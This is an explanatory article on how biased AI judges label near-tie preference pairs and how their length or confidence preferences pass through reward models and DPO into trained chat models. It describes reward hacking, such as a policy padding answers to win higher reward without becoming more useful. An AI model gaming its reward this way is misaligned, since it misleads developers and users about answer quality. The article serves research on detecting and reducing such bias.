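# How AI Judges' Biases Decide Close Preference Labels and Can Lead to Reward Hacking

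## How AI judges label preference pairs, and what a near-tie is

Preference training is a late stage in training a chat model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, label the better answer in each pair "chosen" and the other "rejected", and adjust the model so that text like the chosen answers becomes more probable and text like the rejected ones less probable. Each labelled pair is called a preference pair. People originally did the labelling, but human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now prompt a second language model, called the judge, to pick the better answer or score each one.

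A judge also labels near-ties, which are pairs whose two answers are about equally good. If it chose between them at random, its errors in each direction should largely cancel out. But a judge may consistently favor long answers, a confident tone, tidy formatting or text like its own. Its labels would then reward those features across many pairs, and the trained model might learn to produce them without becoming more useful.

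### From a prompt to a stored label

Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" The language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer by drawing one word after another from a probability distribution, so its answers to the same prompt vary. Two of its answers correctly explain that water expands when it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. One takes 60 words, while the other takes 160, repeats the point in different words and sounds more assured ("there is no doubt that").

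*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways developers can put these answers to the judge. For a pairwise verdict, the judge receives the question with both answers and picks one or declares a tie. For an absolute score, the judge grades each answer on its own, and the developers compare the grades. Separate grading requires fewer judgments when there are many answers, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss subtle differences between a specific pair.

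The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a current process that uses absolute scores to label pairs for a family of Japanese and English models. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 10, considering usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the best score was above 6 and the two scores differed by at least 2. They also dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. About 154,000 pairs remained for the smaller of the two models. The two answers about ice would certainly have failed the length test, and probably the score test too.

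Other developers filter differently. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a study of how to make a small model's writing sound more like speech, had the judge compare the two texts in each of 382 pairs twice and kept the 307 pairs on which both verdicts agreed. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the developers couldn't afford human labels and ranked the policy's own answers mainly by scores from Gemini 3.5 Flash.

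The usual record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not how strongly the judge preferred the chosen one. A pair scored 10 and 3 is therefore stored the same way as a pair scored 8 and 6.

### How a model learns from the label

Training has to turn these stored choices into numbers. Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use it in this form:

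$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score, or reward, of an answer to that prompt. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the first answer scores 0.2 higher, it is 55%, and if it scores 3 higher, it is 95%. Under this model, the label on a close pair is therefore nearly random.

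One way to use the formula is to train a reward model, a separate network that scores each answer. Training adjusts the network to score chosen answers above rejected ones by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

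Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the policy's own probabilities can play the part of the reward. The policy then learns from the pairs by minimising this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(x_i, y_{w,i}) - g(x_i, y_{l,i})\big]\Big), \qquad g(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

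The loss is averaged over the $N$ stored pairs, numbered by $i$. The policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, so the fraction in $g$ measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. The constant $\beta$ controls how close the policy stays to the reference. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

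Neither loss has a term for how much better the chosen answer was. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders against the label. At the first step, the policy and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. The two answers about ice then count as much as a pair in which one answer is plainly wrong.

### Quality gaps, surface features and two kinds of error

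The quality gap of a preference pair is the difference between its two answers on the criterion the label should measure. A near-tie is a pair whose quality gap is zero or too small to decide the label reliably.

Both definitions depend on the criterion being judged. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), human annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five separate criteria. They called 72.4% of the pairs tied on truthfulness but only 13.8% tied on overall quality, and the second figure varied from 2.0% in Hindi to 33.5% in Urdu. The two answers about ice are tied on truthfulness, but a reader in a hurry might well prefer the short one overall, and a label meant to measure overall quality should reflect that preference.

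A surface feature is a property of an answer, such as length, tone or formatting, that can differ while quality stays the same. The answers about ice differ in length and in how confident they sound, so it is hard to tell from a single verdict what influenced the judge.

Label errors can be random noise, unrelated to any feature of the answers, or they can come from systematic judge bias, which is a judge's tendency to favour the same surface feature across many pairs more than quality justifies. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests the two separately, flipping some labels at random in one experiment and flipping labels by length in another, so that the data favours shorter answers. A longer answer is often better, so preferring it isn't necessarily bias. To account for this, Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human annotators on the same pairs, and found that ten of the twelve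 judges favoured the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

Reward hacking means raising the training reward without raising the quality that the reward should measure. A mild case would be a policy that learned to get a higher score by padding its explanation of why ice floats.

### True equality and differences that go unseen

A near-tie can occur because the two answers are equally good, or because one is better by a margin too small for the judge or the scale to register. Brocai and Becker (2026) make this point in *Pair Difficulty Matters* about student essays that human raters had marked from 1 to 6. Two essays marked 4 may still differ in quality by less than one step of the scale.

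There is some evidence that such hidden differences are useful in training. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) built DPO pairs from one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. One version drew both at random. The other had the model judge its own solutions, then paired the correct solution it rated highest with the incorrect one it rated lowest. Training on the judged pairs raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt by 5.4% over training on the random pairs. The judge's ratings evidently captured useful differences between solutions with the same correctness, so a judge's choice between two correct answers isn't necessarily arbitrary.

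If two answers are equally good, neither label is wrong, and a biased label can do harm only through what the policy learns across many pairs. If one answer is better but the difference is hard to detect, a judge that decides by length will sometimes reject the better one. The policy then loses information about which answer is better and also learns the judge's length bias. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a training method for unreliable labels, has separate categories for wrong labels and ties.

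### Agreement with people at different quality gaps

In an early measurement, Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench and collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. With ties left out, GPT-4 as a pairwise judge agreed with the human votes 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. When the non-tied votes were grouped by which two models wrote the answers, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models far apart. Even models with similar win rates produce some pairs with an obvious winner, so this comparison probably understates how hard the closest pairs were to judge.

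In *ReFigBench* (2026), AI systems rebuilt scientific figures as editable slides, GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100, and people compared pairs of slides side by side. The table shows how often people chose the higher-scoring slide, among comparisons where they chose one. The last column uses the average of three runs of the judge.

| Difference between the judge's scores | Agreement, one run | Agreement, mean of three runs |
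|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to under 5 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to under 10 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

When the gap was below two points, the judge's ordering barely predicted what people chose. *ReFigBench* treats these cases as genuine ties. That is plausible, since two people agreed on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs that more than one person had compared. But the figures would look much the same if people were seeing a difference that the judge missed. The task is also narrow, and the gap in the table is the judge's own estimate.

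Brocai and Becker measured how far apart two passages were without relying on the AI judge. They used a scale based on teachers' comparisons of how easy school reading passages were to understand. They then gave pairs of passages to six small judges in both orders. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict when the order was swapped on 96% of the pairs furthest apart and on 66% of the closest. All six judges were less consistent on closer pairs, both for the passages and for a set of student essays.

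### Why close pairs become common late in training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) describes the online form of DPO, in which the current policy writes the candidate answers for each new batch of labels. An early policy makes frequent mistakes, so often only one of its two answers contains an error. As the policy improves, bad answers become rare, and the two candidates differ mostly in wording, length and emphasis.

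Zheng and colleagues came across this situation when they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. The two answers were so similar that people could not always tell them apart, and GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases when the researchers swapped the order.

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a trained practitioner agreed with the judge over repeated rounds of DPO. The practitioner, who could not see the judge's scores, compared 20 pairs from each of four rounds and agreed with the judge on 90% in round 3, 80% in round 6, 65% in round 9 and 75% in round 12. The researchers suggest that agreement fell because both candidates had become competent and differed only in subtle matters of timing and phrasing. That explanation is reasonable, but the fall from 90% to 65% is a difference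 of only five pairs, all judged by one person.

The number of near-ties also depends on the source of the answers. In *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), three judges scored two models' answers to 2,134 questions on European financial regulation. All three favoured the same answer on 40.2% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Only 16.8% of the questions passed a further test for a strong preference, and the researchers discarded the rest. Such a strict filter keeps most near-ties out of the training data, but it also removes most of the data.

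### The claim as a chain

The claim that judge bias on near-ties leads to reward hacking has four links:

1. A substantial share of the pairs used in training are near-ties.
2. On those pairs the judge leans towards a surface feature, and leans the same way each time.
3. The reward model, or the reward implicit in DPO, comes to give credit for that feature.
4. The policy produces more of the feature, and the quality of its answers does not rise to match.

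Evidence that a bias affects one step does not show that it affects the next. A judge may be strongly biased on pairs that a filter later removes, and a reward model may learn a bias too weak to change what the policy writes.

Brocai and Becker also give a reason to doubt that close pairs matter much. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a wrong verdict on a close pair is unsurprising and does little damage to a ranking built from many comparisons. They consider a judge that gets the clear pairs right and falls back on length for the close ones much better than one that gets the close pairs right and the clear ones wrong. However, their argument is about ranking a fixed collection of texts. A policy in training writes new texts after each update, so if the labels favour length, it can write longer ones.

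## Why random label errors cancel and shared preferences add up

A simple formula for the judge shows how random errors differ from a shared preference. Call the two answers in a preference pair A and B. Let $\Delta q$ be the quality gap between them, positive when A is better, and let $\Delta s$ be the difference in one surface feature, such as the number of extra words in A. Suppose the judge chooses A with this probability:

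$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma(a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta s)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with each answer's score equal to $a$ times its quality plus $b$ times its surface feature. Here $a$ measures how strongly the judge responds to quality, and $b$ measures the judge's systematic bias, which is zero for an unbiased judge. The formula leaves out other influences on the verdict, such as the order in which the judge reads the answers.

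### A worked example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, let $a = 2$ and let $b = 0.5$ for every 100 extra words. The two answers about why ice floats differ by 100 words. If they are equally good, the judge picks the longer one with probability $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 62%.

Across 10,000 such pairs, the longer answer wins about 2,450 more times than it loses. If the judge tossed a coin instead, the expected lead would be 0, with a standard deviation of 100. The lead from a steady preference grows in proportion to the number of pairs, while the standard deviation of coin tosses grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 pairs, the lead would be about 24 and the standard deviation 10. With a million, the lead would be about 245,000 and the standard deviation 1,000.

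The same judge is much harder to sway when one answer is clearly better:

| How much better the shorter answer is | Longer answer wins, unbiased judge | Longer answer wins, biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% |
| 1 unit | 11.9% | 18.2% |
| 2 units | 1.8% | 2.9% |

The bias adds 0.5 to the log-odds in every row. (The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the number inside $\sigma$.) But the change in the win rate falls from 12 percentage points on a tie to about one point in the last row.

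### What random flips do

Now suppose something flips each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answers look like. If the judge would have chosen A with probability $p$, the recorded label favours A with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ shrink the average lean by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ but don't change its direction as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. At a flip rate of 20% the factor is 0.6, so the longer answer wins 57% of ties instead of 62%, and its lead in 10,000 pairs falls from about 2,450 to about 1,470. The flips weaken the judge's preference for quality in the same way. This makes the data less informative but adds no new feature for the policy to optimize.

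Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a correction for this kind of noise. Write $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with recorded chosen answer $w$ and rejected answer $l$, and $\mathcal{L}(l,w)$ for the loss with that label reversed. Robust DPO minimises

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_\varepsilon = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

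Let $L$ be the loss under the correct label and $L'$ the loss under the wrong one. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the label is correct and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'$. With probability $\varepsilon$ the label is wrong and the numerator is $(1-\varepsilon)L' - \varepsilon L$. On average the $L'$ terms cancel and $(1-2\varepsilon)L$ remains, so dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives the loss on clean labels.

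Developers have to estimate or tune $\varepsilon$ to use the correction, which also can't restore the lost information. Chowdhury and colleagues showed that their bound on the error in the policy's parameters grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so training needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, or 2.8 times as many at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

If the problem is a biased judge, robust DPO makes it worse. Suppose no labels were flipped, and the longer answer wins 62% of ties only because $b = 0.5$. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ corrects the 62% as if noise had weakened a stronger preference. The corrected win rate is $(0.622 - 0.2)/0.6$, or 70%, which raises the target score difference from 0.5 to about 0.87.

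### Errors that depend on the pair

A judge probably makes more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones. Researchers who study classification describe this as noise near a decision boundary, the line between examples with different correct labels. For preference pairs, the boundary is at $\Delta q = 0$.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, showed that such noise can leave the best possible classifier unchanged. This holds if the flip rate, which may vary from one example to the next, stays below one half and is the same whichever label is correct. A learner flexible enough to represent that classifier will then find it with enough data. In a simulation with 5,000 examples, where the flip rate was close to one half at the boundary and fell with distance from it, their method still classified 99.46% of clean test examples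 correctly.

Learning how strong each preference is requires stronger assumptions about label errors than learning which answer is better. If clean labels would favour A 90% of the time in one pair and 70% in another, flip rates of 40% and 5% change these figures to 58% and 68%, so the stronger preference looks weaker. Menon and colleagues proved that noise concentrated near the boundary preserves the order of preference strengths, provided the flip rates depend only on how close the example is to the boundary and the difference between them meets a further condition. A preference for length violates the first condition because the flip rates then also depend on length.

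*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates boundary noise in preference training and reports that its methods were robust to it. However, this noise affects labels for which of two preference pairs shows the stronger preference, and it is not biased towards any surface feature.

A formula used by Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, allows flips in the two directions to have different rates. Let $\eta$ be the probability that a clean label favours A. Let $\varepsilon_A$ be the chance that noise turns a label for A into one for B, and $\varepsilon_B$ the chance of the reverse. The share of recorded labels that favour A is

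$$q = (1-\varepsilon_A)\,\eta + \varepsilon_B\,(1-\eta).$$

On a tie, $\eta$ is one half and $q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$. Equal flip rates therefore leave a tie at 50%, however high they are. If A is the longer answer and gets 62% of the labels, flips towards it are about 24 percentage points more likely than flips away from it.

Such a bias also reverses the majority verdict on pairs close to a tie. In the worked example, an answer with 100 extra words wins more often than it loses as long as it is less than 0.25 units worse. With 400 extra words, it can be almost a full unit worse. Collecting more labels from the same judge makes the majority more likely to favour the worse answer. *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) finds the same limit for a classifier that labels each example by a vote of its nearest neighbours. With enough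 data, it classifies most examples correctly, and the noise still causes errors only where it has made the wrong label more common than the right one.

The effect of label errors also depends on the learner. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives conditions under which nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines remain reliable when errors depend on an example's features. Linear discriminant analysis, a simpler method, typically does not converge to the best classifier under label noise unless the two classes are equally common.

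*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested robust DPO on label noise that depends on the pair. The paper used features such as length to compute each pair's flip probability, then reversed every label whose probability passed a threshold. With 40% of labels reversed, a small model trained with robust DPO ordered 47.67% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.87% for ordinary DPO. Robust DPO assumes that every pair has the same flip rate, but here the rate was 100% for pairs above the threshold and zero for the rest.

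Xu and colleagues propose estimating a separate flip probability for each pair, and their method reached 70.77% on the same test. Its length features are the average of the two answers' lengths and the absolute difference between those lengths, which stay the same when the answers swap places. The flip model can therefore learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ a lot, but it can't represent a preference for the longer answer.

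Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, proved that when errors can depend on both the example and its correct label, noisy labels alone are not enough to learn a reliable classifier. The learner also needs some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Developers can tell from a judge's labels that it prefers longer answers, but to tell how much of that preference is justified by quality, they need another measure of quality, such as careful human comparisons.

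### How training absorbs a shared preference

A reward model can't detect why one answer wins more often. Qu and colleagues show that for any one pair, the score difference that minimises the DPO loss is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the share of labels favouring A. If $q$ is 62%, the difference is about 0.5, which matches the judge's bias in the worked example.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that reward models absorb errors in a consistent direction. The paper considers human raters whose judgments may shift under stress. Suppose raters make 20% of the labels under stress, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain type of answer. Overall, they then choose that type three percentage points more often, so its share in a pair that should be at 50% rises to 53%. A reward model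 that fits this exactly gives the favoured answer an extra 0.12 of reward.

The three-point shift remains in the average even if every rater works independently. If raters also share working conditions and make similar errors, each additional label adds less information. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide as much information as about 48 independent raters.

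Reinforcement learning can then magnify the effect of the extra reward. In the idealised case, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting model, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer relative to the other by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, which is about 3.3 if $\lambda$ is 0.1.

This is a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measured no real raters. The same arithmetic applies to an AI judge, but it doesn't imply that bias matters more in near-ties. A shift from 50% to 53% changes the reward difference by 0.12, while a shift from 90% to 93% changes it by 0.39. If a bias added the same number of percentage points everywhere, clear pairs would distort the reward more than close ones. The judge formula instead assumes a constant shift in log-odds. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the judge.

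### Why close pairs keep their influence during training

In DPO and reward-model training, the size of each pair's update depends on the margin $m$, the amount by which the model currently scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, so its gradient weights each pair by $1-\sigma(m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4.

As training goes on, the model learns to separate the clear pairs, so their weights fall, while near-ties keep margins close to zero. Once the clear pairs reach a margin of 4, one near-tie has as much weight as about 28 of them.

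If the labels on near-ties are random, these updates push in opposite directions and mostly cancel. But if the judge picks the longer answer 62.2% of the time, the average push towards it at the start is $0.622 - 0.5$, or 0.122 per pair. The push shrinks as the model learns the preference, and stops when the model scores the longer answer 0.5 higher, because its predicted win rate then matches the labels. The weights help explain why near-ties dominate the later updates, but they don't make the model learn a stronger preference than the judge has.

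### The objection that near-ties change nothing

Suppose that across all pairs $\Delta q$ and $\Delta s$ are unrelated, and that $\Delta s$ has a standard deviation of 1, or 100 words. If $\Delta q$ also has a standard deviation of 1, length accounts for

$$\frac{b^2}{a^2 + b^2} = \frac{0.25}{4.25} \approx 6\%$$

of the variance in the judge's log-odds. If the standard deviation of $\Delta q$ falls to 0.1 late in training, the $a^2$ term shrinks to 0.04 and length accounts for 0.25 out of 0.29, or 86%.

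With enough data, a reward model would learn the same weight on length from either set of pairs, provided that it can represent both quality and length and that the formula holds for every pair with the same $a$ and $b$. Training then amounts to estimating $a$ and $b$, which come out at 2 and 0.5. In both sets, the judge treats 100 extra words as worth $b/a$, or 0.25, units of quality, and adding or removing near-ties doesn't change that ratio. The 86% figure describes what decides the labels in one set of pairs, while the reward model learns how the judge trades length against quality.

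Chowdhury and colleagues formally showed that, for policies that score answers as a weighted sum of fixed features, training recovers the correct weights as long as the differences in every feature, and in every combination of features, vary. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to the smallest spread among these differences, so it grows tenfold when the spread of $\Delta q$ falls from 1 to 0.1. If every pair were an exact tie, the data would contain no information about $a$.

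Even if the objection is right, the bias can do harm, because a policy can earn as much reward by adding 400 words as by improving its answer by a full unit, and adding words is probably easier. But near-ties would not be the cause, so filtering them out would not help. Developers would have to correct the judge's preference itself.

### Four conditions under which near-ties matter

Near-ties can matter only if one of the assumptions fails or the effect comes from something other than the ratio. This could happen in four main ways.

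If the judge relies more on the surface feature when quality is close, $b$ is not constant. For example, it might be 0.5 on clear pairs and 1.5 on ties, where the longer answer would win 82% of the time. Removing near-ties would then lower the learned ratio $b/a$, because they would carry a stronger bias than the rest of the data. Researchers can test this by comparing the feature's effect on the log-odds at different quality gaps. A larger change in the win rate on close pairs isn't enough evidence, because the formula predicts it even when $b$ is constant.

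**The policy's candidate answers stop differing in quality.** The reward model may have the same ratio as before, but it has less variation in quality to select from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training makes models more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and part of its result applies to any feature. When optimisation is weak, the average amount of a feature changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward among the starting policy's answers. If quality and length are unrelated, the change in quality is proportional to $a$ times the variance of quality, and the change in length to $b$ times the variance of length.

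In the worked example, when quality and length both have a spread of 1, each unit of improvement in quality comes with 25 extra words. When the spread of quality falls to 0.1, each unit comes with 2,500 extra words, because quality has almost stopped improving while length grows no faster. This condition predicts that the trade-off gets worse in later training rounds even if the reward model stays the same. It also predicts that adding more varied answers would help if some of them were better.

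**Limited data favours features that are easy to learn.** A reward model can measure length almost perfectly but has to infer quality from the content. With 500 pairs and a quality spread of 0.1, the standard formula for logistic regression gives a standard error of about 0.9 for the estimate of $a$, the weight on quality, and about 0.1 for $b$, the weight on length. The model would detect the preference for length quite reliably, but its estimate of the weight on quality would be imprecise. With 10,000 pairs, the standard errors fall to about 0.2 and 0.02.

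More data does not help if the reward model cannot assess quality accurately. Suppose its estimates of $\Delta q$ contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. These errors make quality look less important than it is, so the learned ratio $b/a$ rises from 0.25 to about 0.31 when the true quality spread is 1, and to about 6.5 when it is 0.1. Near-ties would then distort the reward badly, although two similar answers may share some errors, which would reduce the effect.

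Under this condition, a more capable reward model should learn a ratio closer to the judge's. The prediction about data size is less certain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research on image classifiers, which found that models can exaggerate biases in their training data and that this exaggeration does not steadily decline as the data grows.

**A deterministic judge turns a slight preference into a fixed rule.** If a judge that favors the longer answer in 62% of exact ties always returns its more probable verdict, the longer answer wins every tie, and its lead in 10,000 pairs rises from about 2,450 to 10,000. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts has a similar effect, because it reduces random variation but strengthens the underlying preference. With five votes, the longer answer wins about 72% of ties.

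The effect depends on how close in quality the two answers in each pair are. If the differences in quality and length both follow normal distributions, a deterministic judge picks the longer answer in 58% of pairs when the quality spread is 1 and in 88% when it is 0.1. At a spread of 0.1, a judge that sampled its verdicts would pick the longer answer in only about 60% of pairs.

Even so, the labels still change from one answer to the other at the point where 100 words offset 0.25 units of quality, so a reward model that represented both features could still recover the right ratio. The learned scores differ in size, however. The optimum of $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ is 0.5 when the longer answer wins q = 62% of ties, but it grows without limit as $q$ approaches 100%. Training therefore keeps pushing the model towards longer answers, on average, until it ends or some other constraint stops it. The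 preference for length should be stronger after longer training on fixed verdicts, and weaker if developers record the judge's probabilities and train on those.

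## What training on randomly flipped labels shows

In theory, random flips weaken a preference without changing its direction. Researchers can test this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs and training on the altered data. Most of these experiments train only a reward model, and only a few also train a policy.

### How much accuracy survives

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the model scored the chosen answer higher. They concluded that accuracy was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their accuracy.

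The lower figure, 78.9%, came from Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. It is worse than it sounds, because random guessing orders half of all pairs correctly. If a model trained on clean labels reached 70% accuracy, a model that had learned nothing would still keep 71% of that. On UltraFeedback, which an AI judge labelled, every model kept at least 93.3% of its clean-label accuracy.

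Shen and colleagues found that flipping labels moved the models' predicted probabilities towards 50% but rarely reversed them. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't measure this loss of confidence. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of labels reduced the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the model trained without flipped labels had been overconfident.

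Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with graded labels in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model on HelpSteer2, whose labels run from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better), after replacing some labels with a random draw from the seven grades. A random grade is equally likely to favour either answer, so replacing a quarter of the labels weakens the average preference about as much as flipping an eighth of them. The table gives accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks.

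| Labels replaced at random | Comparable flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

With 25% of labels replaced, the model matched the clean baseline on RM-Bench but scored 0.039 lower on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues say that performance at this rate matches the baseline. The lower score may be ordinary variation between training runs, since other scores in the same experiment moved by about as much in no consistent order. Accuracy clearly declined at higher rates, although the model still learned something useful with three quarters of its labels replaced.

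The same paper also tested "systematic shift noise", which moved a label one grade up or down with equal probability. The RewardBench score was 0.846 even when every label was shifted. Each shift changed how strong a preference looked, but it was as likely to favour the first answer as the second, whatever their length or tone, so the noise was not systematic in the sense that matters for reward hacking. If the labels had always moved one grade towards the longer answer, the model could have learned to prefer longer answers. The harm therefore depends less on how many labels are wrong than on whether the errors correlate with a feature of the answers.

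### A weaker signal behind steady accuracy

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs and trained two reward models on them, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). He measured accuracy and, to capture what it misses, the average reward margin between the chosen and rejected answers.

The margin fell to half its clean value at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points at 10% flips, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%, before dropping to chance at 50%. The formula for random flips predicts that a slight preference halves at a flip rate of 25%, and a 95% preference at about 15%. Gemma's margin halved only at a higher flip rate than either, so the formula is only a rough guide to a network trained for a single pass through the data.

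Even at low swap rates, the rankings changed more than accuracy did. With 10% of labels swapped, the model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the clean model, and with 30% swapped, it ordered 20% differently. Many of these changes must have corrected the clean model's mistakes, or accuracy would have fallen further. The changes probably occurred mostly on pairs where the clean model had only a slight preference.

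HH-RLHF was also noisy before any labels were flipped. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used error-detection software that flagged 39% of HH-RLHF's labels as suspect, compared with 6% of UltraFeedback's. This may explain why Shen and colleagues found UltraFeedback more tolerant of flips. But if all the flagged HH-RLHF labels were random errors, no model could agree with more than about 61% of the dataset's labels. Wu's clean DeBERTa model agreed with about two thirds, so some of the flagged labels are probably close calls.

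Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, which means picking the highest-scoring of N answers. A small Gemma model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model picked from groups of 1 to 64 answers, and the reward model trained on unswapped labels graded the picks. With no labels swapped, selection raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as more labels were swapped, and when half were swapped, the selected answers were no better than random ones.

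The result at 50% is unsurprising, because labels contain no information about quality when half of them are randomly swapped. Wu also points out that the highest score rose with the number of candidates for every reward model, even the one trained on these labels. This would happen with any scorer, including a random number generator, because the highest of 64 scores tends to exceed the highest of eight. A developer who watches only the training reward therefore can't tell a useful reward model from a useless one.

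### Length preferences without a length signal

Wu found that a reward model trained with half the labels swapped tended to give longer answers higher scores, rather than scoring arbitrarily. He reports a correlation of 0.39 between score and length, against 0.16 for the model trained on clean labels.

The 0.16 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, while the 0.39 is a Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order, so comparing them does not show that the correlation more than doubled. The Pearson correlation rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.22 at swap rates of 10% and 20% and 0.29 at 30%, then fell to 0.15 at 50%. The rise as moderate noise weakened the labels fits the prediction that a weak signal favours features that are easy to learn.

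Wu attributes the low Pearson correlation at 50% to scores being compressed towards zero. But dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the correlation. A few extreme scores, or a curved relationship between score and length, would explain it better.

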